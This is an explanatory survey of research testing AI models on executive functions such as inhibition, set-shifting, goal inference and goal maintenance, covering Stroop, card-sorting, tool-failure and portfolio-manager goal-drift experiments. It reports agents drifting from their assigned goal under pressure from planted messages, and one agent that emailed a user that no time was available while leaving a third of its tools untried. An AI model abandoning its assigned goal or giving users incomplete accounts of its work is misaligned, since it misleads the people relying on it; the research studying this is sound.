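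Claude 3.5 Sonnet also recognised the test without performing it well. In January 2025 the researchers gave it a picture of ten conflicting words and no instructions. According to PNAS Nexus, Claude identified the Stroop test and began listing the words with their colours, but got three of the ten wrong. In this it resembled the people in Duncan's experiment who could state a rule they were not following, although Claude had chosen its own task.

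In September 2025 the researchers ran a follow-up with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar quotes them as finding only "slight" improvements over the earlier models. That counts against the common objection that the study's results only reflect two outdated models. However, the follow-up is weaker evidence than the main experiment because its sample was smaller, and it is not direct evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

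### Is this a structural limit?

Patel and colleagues think the transformer design is the cause. In their published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, they call transformer attention "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts. Patel told Dolan that in human attention a rule can block the habitual response from the start and keep blocking it. Transformer attention can only give that response less weight, which on this view stops being enough as the list grows.

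The results are consistent with this explanation, but they don't rule out others. All five models are transformers, so the results don't show whether a model of another design would do better. The models may also have failed because their training data contained few long lists of coloured words, or because of how they process images.

Patel concedes some of this. He told Dolan that "we are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task" and that more training data could probably make them reliable on longer lists. He would regard that as a skill learned for one task through exposure, not the general control that people have. The distinction is reasonable, but it means the Stroop test alone can't settle the argument. If a later model handled 40 words easily, it might have either general control or a lot of practice. To tell which, researchers would need to test it on a conflict that wasn't in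 its training data.

#### Evidence from larger models

The large models in the text battery are also transformers, and most of them showed no more Stroop interference than people did. The transformer architecture evidently does not prevent a model from resolving this conflict when it answers one item at a time. But those models did not have to name 40 colours in one reply, so their scores do not show whether control weakens over a long list.

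Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Patel's. They gave 47 image-reading models 4,410 questions, including Stroop and flanker tests and more realistic conflicts, such as a photograph of a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Conflict lowered accuracy across the models, but larger models handled it better. The researchers infer that control can emerge from training larger networks, without a special mechanism.

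Wang and colleagues also included harder versions with two conflicts at once. On the incongruent trials in these versions, small models performed at chance and larger models did worse than chance. A model scores below chance only if it systematically favors the wrong answer. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the larger models had understood enough of the question for the conflict to affect their answers, while the small ones were guessing. They compare the larger models' errors to the mistakes people make when forced to answer very quickly.

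The comparison is only an analogy between a model's size and the time a person has to think. The study is good evidence that larger models resolve more of these conflicts, but it used separate multiple-choice questions instead of long lists, so it doesn't show that they could keep this up for 40 words in a row.

#### Problems with reading the picture

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, give a reason to be less sure that the near-perfect scores on X strings rule out poor vision as the explanation. They tested CLIP, an older model that converts a picture into a set of numbers and scores how well different captions match it. They showed it single colour words in different inks and had it choose among captions naming ten possible colours.

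When the word and ink colour conflicted, CLIP identified the word 97.8 per cent of the time but the ink colour only about 20 per cent. When Teker and colleagues scrambled the letters so that they no longer spelled a colour, CLIP chose the correct ink colour about 78 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude showed much the same pattern with words and X strings, but CLIP doesn't carry out instructions. It converts the picture into numbers before comparing it with any caption, and the researchers found that the word affected those numbers more than the ink colour did. Altering the numbers associated with words also changed CLIP's choice fairly reliably, while altering those associated with colour had much less effect.

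Some of the apparent failure to suppress reading could therefore arise while the model encodes the image. A word would make the colour harder to recover, so X strings would be easy and words difficult, as in Patel's results. The remedy would be a better image representation, whereas Patel proposes adding a control mechanism.

This probably isn't the whole explanation for GPT-4o. It named 91 per cent of the colours correctly when there were only five conflicting words, so it must have been able to recover the colours from those pictures. But it has much more to separate in a picture with 40 words, and OpenAI has not published enough about how GPT-4o processes images to say how well it preserves the colours.

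The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. Teker and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, the same single-word pictures with different prompts. It named the ink colour correctly on 60 per cent of conflicting pictures when asked for the ink colour, but on only 31 per cent when the prompt also told it to ignore the written word. They suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn attention to it. Accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 per cent across nine more prompts, so none removed the interference completely.

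#### Solving the test with code or written reasoning

Models that can run code often solve the long lists perfectly. TechRadar reports that GPT-5 did so in its "Thinking" mode by writing and running a program. Patel told Dolan that running code avoids the test, as does working through the answer in a reasoning trace. People can cheat in the same way by blurring their vision so they can't read the words, and a psychologist would throw out the result.

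This is convincing for code. A program that measures the colour of the pixels never reads the word, so it has no habit to suppress. Its perfect score shows that the whole system can name colours, but is not evidence of the model's inhibitory control.

The argument is weaker for written reasoning. In the flanker test, a model writing a trace still has the misleading letters in its context and has to pick out the middle one. The trace gives it more steps to do this but doesn't remove the conflict. Similarly, a model that lists the ink colour of each word in turn has to override the word's meaning each time it writes a colour. Patel would still object that a person isn't supposed to need such a procedure. That objection is fair if the aim is to compare a model's immediate responses with a person's, but there is less reason to forbid written reasoning if the aim is to find out whether a model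 can keep to an instruction.

An agent that can run code still has to realise when it needs to. Patel observed that some models were inconsistent about whether they used code. An agent that usually writes a program but sometimes just looks at the picture could be perfect on one run and badly wrong on the next, even with the same tools.

### When a familiar word has a new meaning

A habitual response can also influence a model that still answers correctly, in which case the model's accuracy will not show the interference. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) measures this interference by changing the meaning of ordinary words. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" in a glossary, then asks for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The correct answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital".

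Wang compares the probabilities the model gives to these two answers:

preference = ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital)

Here P is the probability of each answer and ln is the natural logarithm. A positive preference means that the model favours "forest". Wang then replaces "doctor" with a word that has no strong association with either answer, such as "class", and measures the preference again. The interference is the difference:

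interference = preference with neutral word − preference with "doctor"

The two possible answers stay the same throughout, so any general preference for the word "forest" or "hospital" largely cancels out. This is the same idea as comparing congruent and incongruent trials in the Stroop test. Wang averages the results for six neutral words so that no single word affects the outcome too much.

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. One nat of interference divides the odds of the correct answer over the habitual one by about 2.7. If the odds of "forest" over "hospital" would otherwise be 20 to 1, one nat reduces them to about 7 to 1, and the model will still usually choose "forest". If they would otherwise be only 2 to 1, one nat makes "hospital" more likely.

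With "doctor" in the glossary, the small model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct preferred "forest" by 8.03 nats, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. With neutral words, the preference averaged 16.64 nats, or roughly 17 million to 1. The interference was therefore 8.61 nats. This lowered the odds greatly, but if the model had to choose between the two words, it would still almost never choose the wrong one.

Wang tested 11 open models or model versions with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using 176 redefined words in four styles of prompt. All 11 showed interference on average, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats, which means the familiar meaning reduced the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 4 to 15. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to show less interference. Arbitrary redefinitions such as "doctor means forest" caused the most, averaging 3.97 nats. Redefining a word as its opposite,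 such as "small" as "big", caused the least, at 1.16 nats.

The design also lets Wang measure how strong the habit is before trying to override it. Without a glossary, the model completes a phrase such as "a word related to doctor is", and Wang records how much it prefers "hospital" to "forest". If interference comes from habit, it should increase with this preference. It did, but only by about 0.09 nats for each extra nat of preference. Wang found no reliable relationship for opposites, possibly because those prompts asked for a synonym instead of a related word.

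In a further experiment on five of the smallest models, Wang tried to undo the interference by copying activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each word, from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one. Copying them at three places (the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question) restored almost all of the lost preference for the correct answer. When the activations for the new meaning came from a different example, the score for the habitual answer still fell, but the score for the correct answer fell further, so the preference did not recover.

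Weakening the habit was therefore not enough, because the model also had to retain the new meaning. Miyake and colleagues faced a similar question with people, whose success on inhibition tests may depend partly on remembering the instructions. The evidence is narrow, since this experiment used only opposites and very small models, but it gives a reason not to attribute every habitual answer to failed suppression alone.

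### Altered versions of familiar puzzles

The habit can also be a whole memorised solution. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If the farmer leaves them alone together, the wolf will eat the goat or the goat will eat the cabbage. The standard solution takes seven crossings. If the puzzle is changed so that the boat can hold all three, one crossing is enough. A model that still gives the seven-crossing solution has probably repeated the memorised one.

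To be more certain, a researcher could use the same kind of control as Wang, an unfamiliar puzzle with the same structure. A model that fails both puzzles may just be bad at the reasoning, but one that fails only the familiar version is probably following the memorised solution. It might also have detected the change and treated it as the user's mistake. Asking the model to state how many items the boat can hold before it solves the puzzle would help to distinguish these cases, though the question might also prompt the model to use a detail it would otherwise have ignored.

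## Switching tasks and adapting to a changed rule

The usual test of set-shifting is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. As in a go/no-go task, the habit forms during the test, but here the rule changes without warning, and the player has to notice the change and work out the new rule.

### The card-sorting test, trial by trial

The player matches each new card to one of four reference cards, which show one red circle, two green triangles, three blue crosses and four yellow stars. The hidden rule is to match by colour, shape or number. After each choice, the player learns only whether it was right. Suppose the rule starts as colour and changes to number after five correct answers in a row.

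| Trial | Card | Player matches by | Hidden rule | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two red crosses | Shape | Colour | Wrong |
| 2 | Four green circles | Number | Colour | Wrong |
| 3 | Three yellow triangles | Colour | Colour | Right |
| 4–7 | Four more cards | Colour | Colour | Right each time |
| 8 | Two blue circles | Colour | Number | Wrong |
| 9 | One green star | Colour | Number | Wrong |
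| 10 | Four red triangles | Shape | Number | Wrong |
| 11 | Three red stars | Number | Number | Right |
| 12–15 | Four more cards | Number | Number | Right each time |

The player could not have avoided the error on trial 8, because nothing had signalled the change. The error on trial 9 is perseverative, because the player uses colour again right after feedback that it is wrong. The answer on trial 10 is also wrong, but shape was a sensible guess. A different kind of mistake would be to abandon colour on trial 6, after three correct answers and with no sign of a change. Psychologists call this a failure to maintain set, where the "set" is the rule the player has settled on.

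Studies count perseverative errors differently. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) includes any wrong answer that follows the previous rule, even the unavoidable one on trial 8. Haznitrama and colleagues start counting at trial 9, because their measure covers only rules that feedback has ruled out since the last change. Error counts from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

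Haznitrama and colleagues score each rule by dividing the number of consecutive correct answers required, which is five, by the number of guesses used. The player above took seven guesses to complete the colour rule, which scores 5 ÷ 7 = .71, and eight to complete the number rule, which scores 5 ÷ 8 = .63. A rule that the player never completes scores zero, and the final score is the average over all the rules in the test. Even an excellent player normally makes one wrong guess after each change, so someone who found the first of six rules at once and made one error after each of the five changes would score .86.

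### Why three studies disagree

GPT-3.5 Turbo got 25.1 per cent of the cards right in a 2024 study by Kennedy and Nowak, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026). Choosing at random among four reference cards would give about the same score. Three later studies reached very different conclusions.

| | de Langis and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | Haznitrama and colleagues |
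|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six open models of 2024 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten models of 2025 |
| When the rule changes | After 10 to 15 turns | After 10 correct answers in a row | After 5 correct answers in a row |
| Measure | Share of cards sorted correctly | Rules completed in 64 cards | 5 ÷ guesses used, averaged over rules |
| Models' results with text cards | .12 to .52, depending on the prompt | 0.3 to 0.5 without written reasoning, 4.6 to 5.0 with it | .23 to .85 on the easy version |
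| People | .77 | 4.7 | .86 with the history in view |

Whether models reasoned in writing before answering explains much of the disagreement. Hao and colleagues prompted each model both to answer straight away and to reason first. With text cards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed an average of 0.5 rules without reasoning and 5.0 with it, and the other two models improved almost as much. Depending on the prompt, the same model could perform at a severely impaired level or at a human level. De Langis and colleagues asked their six main models for only a choice, or for a rule and a choice, which is close to the condition in which Hao's models failed.

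Reasoning was not enough for small models, however. De Langis and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason, which scored between .14 and .30, no better than the ordinary version. Qwen3-8B did somewhat better, with a best score of .53. Many reasoning traces reached the 30,000-token limit without an answer, and some included made-up cards. One trace from Qwen3-8B included the fact that its last answer had been correct, followed by speculation that the rule had changed anyway, which is how a player fails to maintain a set.

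The wording of the instructions also affected scores. Hao and colleagues normally told the models that the rule would be colour, shape or number and never a combination. When they left out the statement about combinations, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 4.8 completed rules to 2.6 and GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only slightly, to 4.7. De Langis and colleagues added explicit advice to keep a rule after correct feedback and change it after an error. This raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from .31 to .50 and Qwen2 72B's from .32 to .48. When they set out similar advice under headings, Qwen2 72B's score rose slightly further, but Gemma 2 27B's dropped to .20, well below the .31 it had scored without advice.

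Such advice also makes set-shifting easier, because the model no longer has to work out what an error means. Haznitrama and colleagues name the possible rules in their prompt and warn that an error may mean the rule has changed. Their human participants received similar guidance, so the comparison is still fair, but a high score shows less about flexibility than it would with the deliberately vague instructions that people traditionally receive.

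Pictures made the task harder for most models. With reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 4.8 rules from pictures, but Gemini 1.5 Pro completed only 2.9 and GPT-4o 2.5. All three could describe the colours, shapes and numbers on the cards almost perfectly. Hao and colleagues suggest that an occasional misreading lowers the score disproportionately, because it makes the right rule look wrong and the model starts searching again.

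Some 2025 models had largely overcome this problem. Haznitrama and colleagues' hard version adds background colour as a fourth possible rule. When this version used pictures, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between .78 and .81, about the same as people who could see the history, while six of the other seven models scored below .28. On the easy text version, eight of the ten models scored at least .76, but GLM 4.6V scored .30 and Qwen3-VL-235B scored .23, so a recent model with written reasoning could still fail.

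To check for contamination, Hao and colleagues replaced the cards with alien planetary systems that differed in their orbits, atmospheres and number of moons. The models did about as well as before, and again only when they wrote out their reasoning, so they cannot have been reciting answers about coloured shapes. But the two tests have the same logic, so a model that had learned a general method for card sorting could have used it on the planetary systems.

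#### What perseverative errors reveal

A model can make few perseverative errors because it never learned a rule. In de Langis's study, these errors made up at most 10 per cent of the models' answers, compared with 12 per cent for healthy adults, even though the models did far worse overall. With the basic prompt, five of the six models got about 31 per cent of the cards right. Sorting every card by colour would score about the same, since colour is the rule for roughly a third of the test.

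A high share of perseverative errors is also easy to misread. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that most of their models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people did the reverse. Most of those models also found the first rule faster than people did. A fast learner makes few other errors but still makes one unavoidable error after each rule change, which some definitions count as perseverative. In Hao's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 6.3 perseverative errors while completing five rules, so about five of them were probably unavoidable.

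GLM 4.5V gives a clearer example of perseveration. On Haznitrama's hard text version, it found the first rule in about seven guesses and never lost a rule after three correct answers in a row, but it completed only three of the eight rules on average. When feedback had already ruled out at least one rule, it chose a ruled-out rule 68 per cent of the time. On the hard picture version, o4-mini made this error less often, but it also lost rules it had found, getting 44 per cent of its later answers wrong after three correct ones in a row.

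### Announced switches between tasks

A user who asks a chatbot to summarise a text and then to solve an equation also changes the task, but does so explicitly, so the model has no hidden rule to discover. It only has to keep the earlier task from affecting the new one, much as people do in the number–letter task, where the position of the stimulus on the screen indicates which judgement to make.

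In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure how switching tasks affects a model's accuracy. They filled a conversation with correctly answered examples of one task, asked a question from another, and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy when given no history. After six news summaries, accuracy on abstract algebra fell by 8 per cent for GPT-4, 10 per cent for GPT-3.5, 19 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 23 per cent for Mistral 7B, relative to their scores without a history. Earlier tasks sometimes helped, and Mistral did 12 per cent better at algebra after six examples of film reviews classified as positive or negative. The estimates were rough, and the uncertainty for GPT-3.5's loss was about as large as the loss.

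Those models are now old. Haznitrama and colleagues later ran two of the same switches on their ten models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered about 96 per cent of the questions correctly, so interference can have lowered their accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points. GLM 4.5V answered only 64 per cent correctly, but the test had no comparison condition, so we can't tell how many of its mistakes the switch caused.

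Switches involving pictures seem to cause more trouble. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura tested GPT-4.1-mini and three open models on six tasks in *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026). The models scored 16 to 40 per cent lower on picture tasks after three examples of a text task than after three examples of the same picture task. When they switched from pictures to text, their scores ranged from almost unchanged to 6 per cent lower. The largest drop, 63 per cent, came when GPT-4.1-mini switched from multiple-choice mathematics to questions about a photograph.

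These figures probably overstate the interference because Kawarada and colleagues compared a switch with a history of the same task. That baseline keeps the number of examples equal, but it also shows the model what a good answer looks like. In Gupta's results for Mistral, six film reviews raised the algebra score by 12 per cent over having no history, while six algebra examples raised it by 33 per cent. The score after film reviews was therefore about 16 per cent lower than after algebra examples, even though it was higher than with no history. Some of the drop on picture tasks may likewise come from losing useful examples. If examples help more with pictures than with text, this could also explain why the effect runs mostly in one direction.

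### When an agent's tools silently stop working

An agent at work is more likely to face a hidden change than a new sorting rule, such as when a service it depends on stops responding while another that does the same job still works. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the card-sorting test to this situation. The user's goal stays the same, unlike in goal drift, and only the way to reach it changes.

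In the main experiment, a simulated user asks an agent to arrange meetings. The agent has three groups of five tools, A, B and C, for finding a free time. The tools take the same inputs and differ only in their names and descriptions. One group works at a time, and calls to the other two return only a failure message. The agent keeps its full history, so it can look back at which tools succeeded.

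#### The branching schedule

Group A works for the first 15 turns, and then B works until turn 40. Ye then saves the session and continues it in three copies. In one copy A starts working again, in another C works for the first time, and in the third B keeps working. At turn 65 each copy splits into three in the same way, which gives nine histories of 90 turns each. Ye runs the whole tree 16 times for each of the four main models.

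The copy in which B continues is the no-shift control. An agent might start using different tools around turn 41 even if nothing changed, perhaps because its context is growing. Since all three copies start from the same saved session, a consistent difference between the control and the others must come from the change of tools.

#### How the score works

Ye first calculates the share of the agent's tool-finding calls that go to the reliable group in each period after a scheduled change point, including the control periods in which nothing changes. Set-shifting accuracy, written Φ, is the product of these shares:

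Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

Suppose an agent always calls one tool from the reliable group and one from another group. Its share is 0.5 in every period, so after three shifts its score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. It might still have completed every task, because Ye counts a turn as complete if the agent makes at least one call to the reliable group, uses the required supporting tools and takes no forbidden action. An agent that used only the reliable group for two periods but never used it in the third would score zero.

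Multiplying the shares also lowers the score as a session gets longer, even if the agent behaves the same way throughout, so scores are comparable only between agents that have been through the same number of periods.

#### Results

The first three results columns show set-shifting accuracy at turn 65, after two periods. The last two cover turns 41 to 65 in the copy where C works for the first time.

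| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time | Turns without a call to C | Turns completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | .28 | .27 | .14 | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | .82 | .41 | .38 | 34% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | .64 | .45 | .15 | 57% | 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | .22 | .31 | .06 | 39% | 60% |

DeepSeek looks much better than GPT-5.5 at adapting to C if judged only by set-shifting accuracy, but GPT-5.5 completed far more of the tasks. GPT-5.5 usually called C along with one or both of the other groups. DeepSeek tended to settle on a single group, which worked very well when the group was right and failed completely when it was wrong.

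GPT-5.5's score is hard to interpret because it was about the same when A started working again (.27) as in the control, where nothing changed (.28). The score was low because the model mixed tools even in a stable environment. DeepSeek's score halved when the tools changed, which is much better evidence of trouble with shifting.

Ye also checked whether the agents had settled on B before it failed, since only then does returning to B count as classic perseveration. In 12 of its 16 runs, DeepSeek had made at least 80 per cent of its calls to B just before the change, and Gemini had done so in 10. When these two agents failed to call C in those runs, they almost always went back to B. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs. Like the small models in de Langis's card-sorting study, it usually failed to form the habit in the first place.

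In one session, MiMo had been using a mixture of A and B. When both failed at turn 41, it kept calling the same tools and never tried C. It then drafted an email saying that no time was available and asking for other days, although C would have found a time. The email was plausible, and the user would not have known from it that the agent had left a third of its tools untried.

Clearer error messages did not solve the problem. In a smaller experiment, Ye had the failed tools report that they were temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5's average score went from .06 to .05 and DeepSeek's stayed about the same, though each model had only four or five runs with the new messages. The patterns also persisted when Ye moved three of the models to a different harness, again with only a few runs.

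#### The adaptive prompt

Ye then added an instruction to keep using the most recently successful tool, switch to another group as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn. GPT-5.5's average over all nine histories rose from .14 to .86, and DeepSeek's from .38 to .74. MiMo's rose only from .13 to .15, and Gemini's from .25 to .32.

The instruction tells the models which strategy to use, much like the advice in de Langis's card-sorting prompts. The gains show that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could follow the strategy but did not adopt it by default. Part of GPT-5.5's improvement comes from how the test is scored, because the prompt discourages the mixing that had lowered its score. But with the instruction, neither model ever failed to call a newly working group, so both also became more reliable. MiMo missed the new group more often than before, even when told the strategy.

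The two models that responded also scored higher than the other two on a general capability index. Four models are too few to establish that capability was the reason they responded, and none of the four was among the strongest available in late 2026.

#### Is calling several groups rigid or sensible?

An agent that calls several groups at once has some protection against a silent failure, because if one group stops working, another may still return an answer. Ye tested Claude Opus 4.8 in six additional runs, where it took much the same approach as GPT-5.5 when C started working. It sent only about a third of its calls to C but completed 99 per cent of the turns.

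The behaviour also varied too much to be called rigid. Opus was not blindly repeating a routine, because when A started working again later in those runs, it made 97 per cent of its calls to A. GPT-5.5 kept to exactly the same combination of groups in only 9 per cent of the periods, compared with 50 to 66 per cent for the other three main models.

Calling every group at once as insurance is harder to justify when tools report failure immediately, as these did. An agent could get the same protection with fewer calls by trying one group, checking the result and trying another only if the first failed. DeepSeek did this in one session with the adaptive prompt. At turn 41 it tried B, then A, then C, and from the next turn it used only C. Calling every group at once makes more sense when a delay would cause problems or when a tool might return a wrong answer without reporting an error.

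The agent's reasons for using several groups also matter, and they depend partly on its instructions. In two other settings, Ye described the same tools either as competing providers of one service or as separate sources that each gave part of the information. GPT-5.5 used all five groups per turn when they were described as complementary in a cloud-storage task, but only about one when they were described as competitors. In the first case, the instructions said that complete information required all the groups, so the agent got a low set-shifting score for following them.

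Ye recommends separately reporting task completion, use of the reliable group and the number of groups called. Reporting the order of the calls would also help, because two agents that each make half their calls to the reliable group receive the same score even if they behave differently. One might try the broken group first on every turn and move to the working one only after that fails, which is perseveration even though the agent completes the task. The other might start with the working group and then check another as a precaution.

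## Setting a goal and keeping to it

The agents in Ye's test had a clear goal throughout, to arrange a meeting, but went wrong in how they tried to reach it. An agent can also misunderstand the goal or lose track of it. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder and to email the finance team when the last invoice arrives. The agent first has to work out what the user would count as tidy, then keep tidying instead of getting drawn into the questions it finds in the documents. When the invoice arrives, perhaps hours later, it has to remember to send the email.

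Remembering the email takes prospective memory, which Burnell and colleagues define as remembering to carry out a planned action when a time or event cues it. They classify it as a kind of memory, and they treat setting and maintaining a goal as a single executive function. For agents, it is more useful to separate prospective memory, goal setting and goal maintenance, because a model that works out the right goal may still fail to act on it.

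In 1996 John Duncan and colleagues introduced the term goal neglect for cases in which people can state a requirement but disregard it, as some did with the plus-and-minus rule. It is hard to rule out that a person briefly forgot the rule. A model's goal is usually in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, and the model can read it at every step unless the harness has cut or summarised the text.

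When an agent departs from a goal it can still read, asking it to state the goal helps show what happened. If it states the right goal while acting against it, the failure is close to goal neglect. If it states a different goal, it seems to have replaced the one it was given.

### Working out an unstated goal

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 small games in which, unlike in most tests, the model isn't told what to achieve. Its instructions mention only that it is playing a game and should win. Each game is played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can use up to five keys, an undo and, in some games, a click on a cell.

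In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. A newcomer does not know that the shape is a bucket or that the pattern is a target. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the player has to experiment.

The paper lists four abilities the games require: exploring, modelling how the environment works, setting a goal, and making and carrying out a plan. It defines goal-setting as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions. Since the model already has the aim of winning, the games test whether it can infer the goal the designer chose, which is a narrower ability than choosing its own goal.

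#### How the games are scored

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = [min(1.15, human actions ÷ agent actions)]²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human figure scores 25 per cent. The Foundation stops a run once the agent has used five times the human figure, so an agent that finishes a level just before that limit scores about 4 per cent. Later levels have more weight in the score.

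The Foundation reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. A typical person may not be able to complete them all.

#### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any frontier model, at 0.5 per cent. Two slightly later models did no better, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks at 160 of their replays to find out why. The models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 could turn and dip the bucket by its sixth move, but it never connected this with the pattern in the corner. In another game it pursued the wrong goal, trying to make whole shapes overlap and treating changes in the top row as progress.

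Both models also kept mistaking the new games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout, then wasted moves following the old games' rules. Winning a level could also reinforce a mistake. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. It carried a version of that theory into the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes, and never recovered.

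Scores rose quickly after that, though part of the rise depends on the harness. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official setup. That setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports much better results from keeping the reasoning between moves and summarising old context instead of cutting it off. With these settings the same model solved all six levels of the paint game, where no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first.

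ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
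| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote each game's rules in its own shorthand, which it used to track the position and plan its moves.

The gap between the harnesses has more to do with keeping a goal than with finding one. On the standard harness, a model that has worked out the aim by its twentieth move must write it down or work it out again later. Extra reasoning helps on that harness, where GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7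 per cent with its effort set to "none". The adapter is arguably closer to the human conditions, because a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a move ago, but the standard harness gives a more even comparison between companies.

A perfect score is good evidence that a model can infer an unstated goal, since it could hardly win so efficiently without knowing what counted as winning. A low score is much less informative, because the model could have failed at any of the four abilities. Many current models still have low scores. ARC Prize's results table lists 10 per cent for Grok 4.7, 6 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 3 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5, all from September or October 2026.

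### Keeping to an assigned goal under pressure

The main test of goal maintenance gives the agent a clear goal and then gives it reasons to do something else. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models the role of portfolio manager at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt assigned one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, representing a financial quarter, the agent received new share prices and could use tools to buy and sell.

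Arike and colleagues sorted the shares into two groups, one for each goal, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. The agent then received messages that pushed it towards the other goal, without any instruction to change its goal. These included unhappy emails from investors and employees, news articles about the success of rival firms, and distracting technical questions on unrelated subjects. Once the agent had begun to drift, it also received approving news articles.

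#### Acting wrongly and failing to act

The researchers ran each agent with the same goal and no pressure, and used this baseline much as psychologists use congruent trials. Their first score covers what the agent does with its money:

action drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal (baseline) − the same share (under pressure)

An agent that put 80 per cent of its available money into the right shares in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2. Unspent money also counts against the agent, because it was repeatedly reminded to invest most of its budget. If the agent does better under pressure than in the baseline, the score is zero.

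The second score is for shares that the agent ought to have sold:

inaction drift = share of the final portfolio that conflicts with the goal (test run) − the same share (baseline)

The inaction drift score applies only when the agent has first followed a different goal and so holds the wrong shares. It might buy only the right shares from then on but still keep the old ones. If the old shares made up 45 per cent of its final portfolio, against 5 per cent in the baseline, its inaction drift would be 0.4 even though its action drift was zero.

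#### Results under pressure alone

All four models drifted over 30 steps when the system prompt only stated the goal. With profit as the goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had action drift scores above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were between 0.5 and 0.6. With emissions as the goal, all four were between 0.25 and 0.37.

A firmer prompt removed most of this drift. Its instructions were that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions completely, or the reverse when the goal was to cut emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case, with the largest relative improvement in the two more capable models.

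The drift under the plainer prompt may not have been a failure of goal maintenance. A human manager whose investors kept writing about pollution might reasonably conclude that the firm no longer wanted profit above all else. Arike and colleagues also found that messages appealing to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value, worked better than blunt demands for a change. Sonnet and GPT-4o may have drifted furthest towards lower emissions partly because they gave weight to such appeals. The firmer prompt makes the intended goal unmistakable, so drift under that prompt is better evidence of a failure to maintain the goal.

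### Returning to a goal after a detour

In a second version of the task, the agent had to pursue profit for a while so that it could cut emissions later. The researchers instructed it to switch back and sell its high-emission shares once a condition was met, such as the firm's assets passing $5 billion. The agent had to look up the figure with a tool and recognise when to switch. The researchers used the firmer prompt throughout and measured drift over the ten steps after the condition was met.

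Arike and colleagues designed this version to see whether an agent would start treating a temporary goal as its real one. It also tests prospective memory, since the agent has to act on an earlier instruction when a cue appears. The agent has to look up the firm's assets, much as a person with an appointment has to check the clock.

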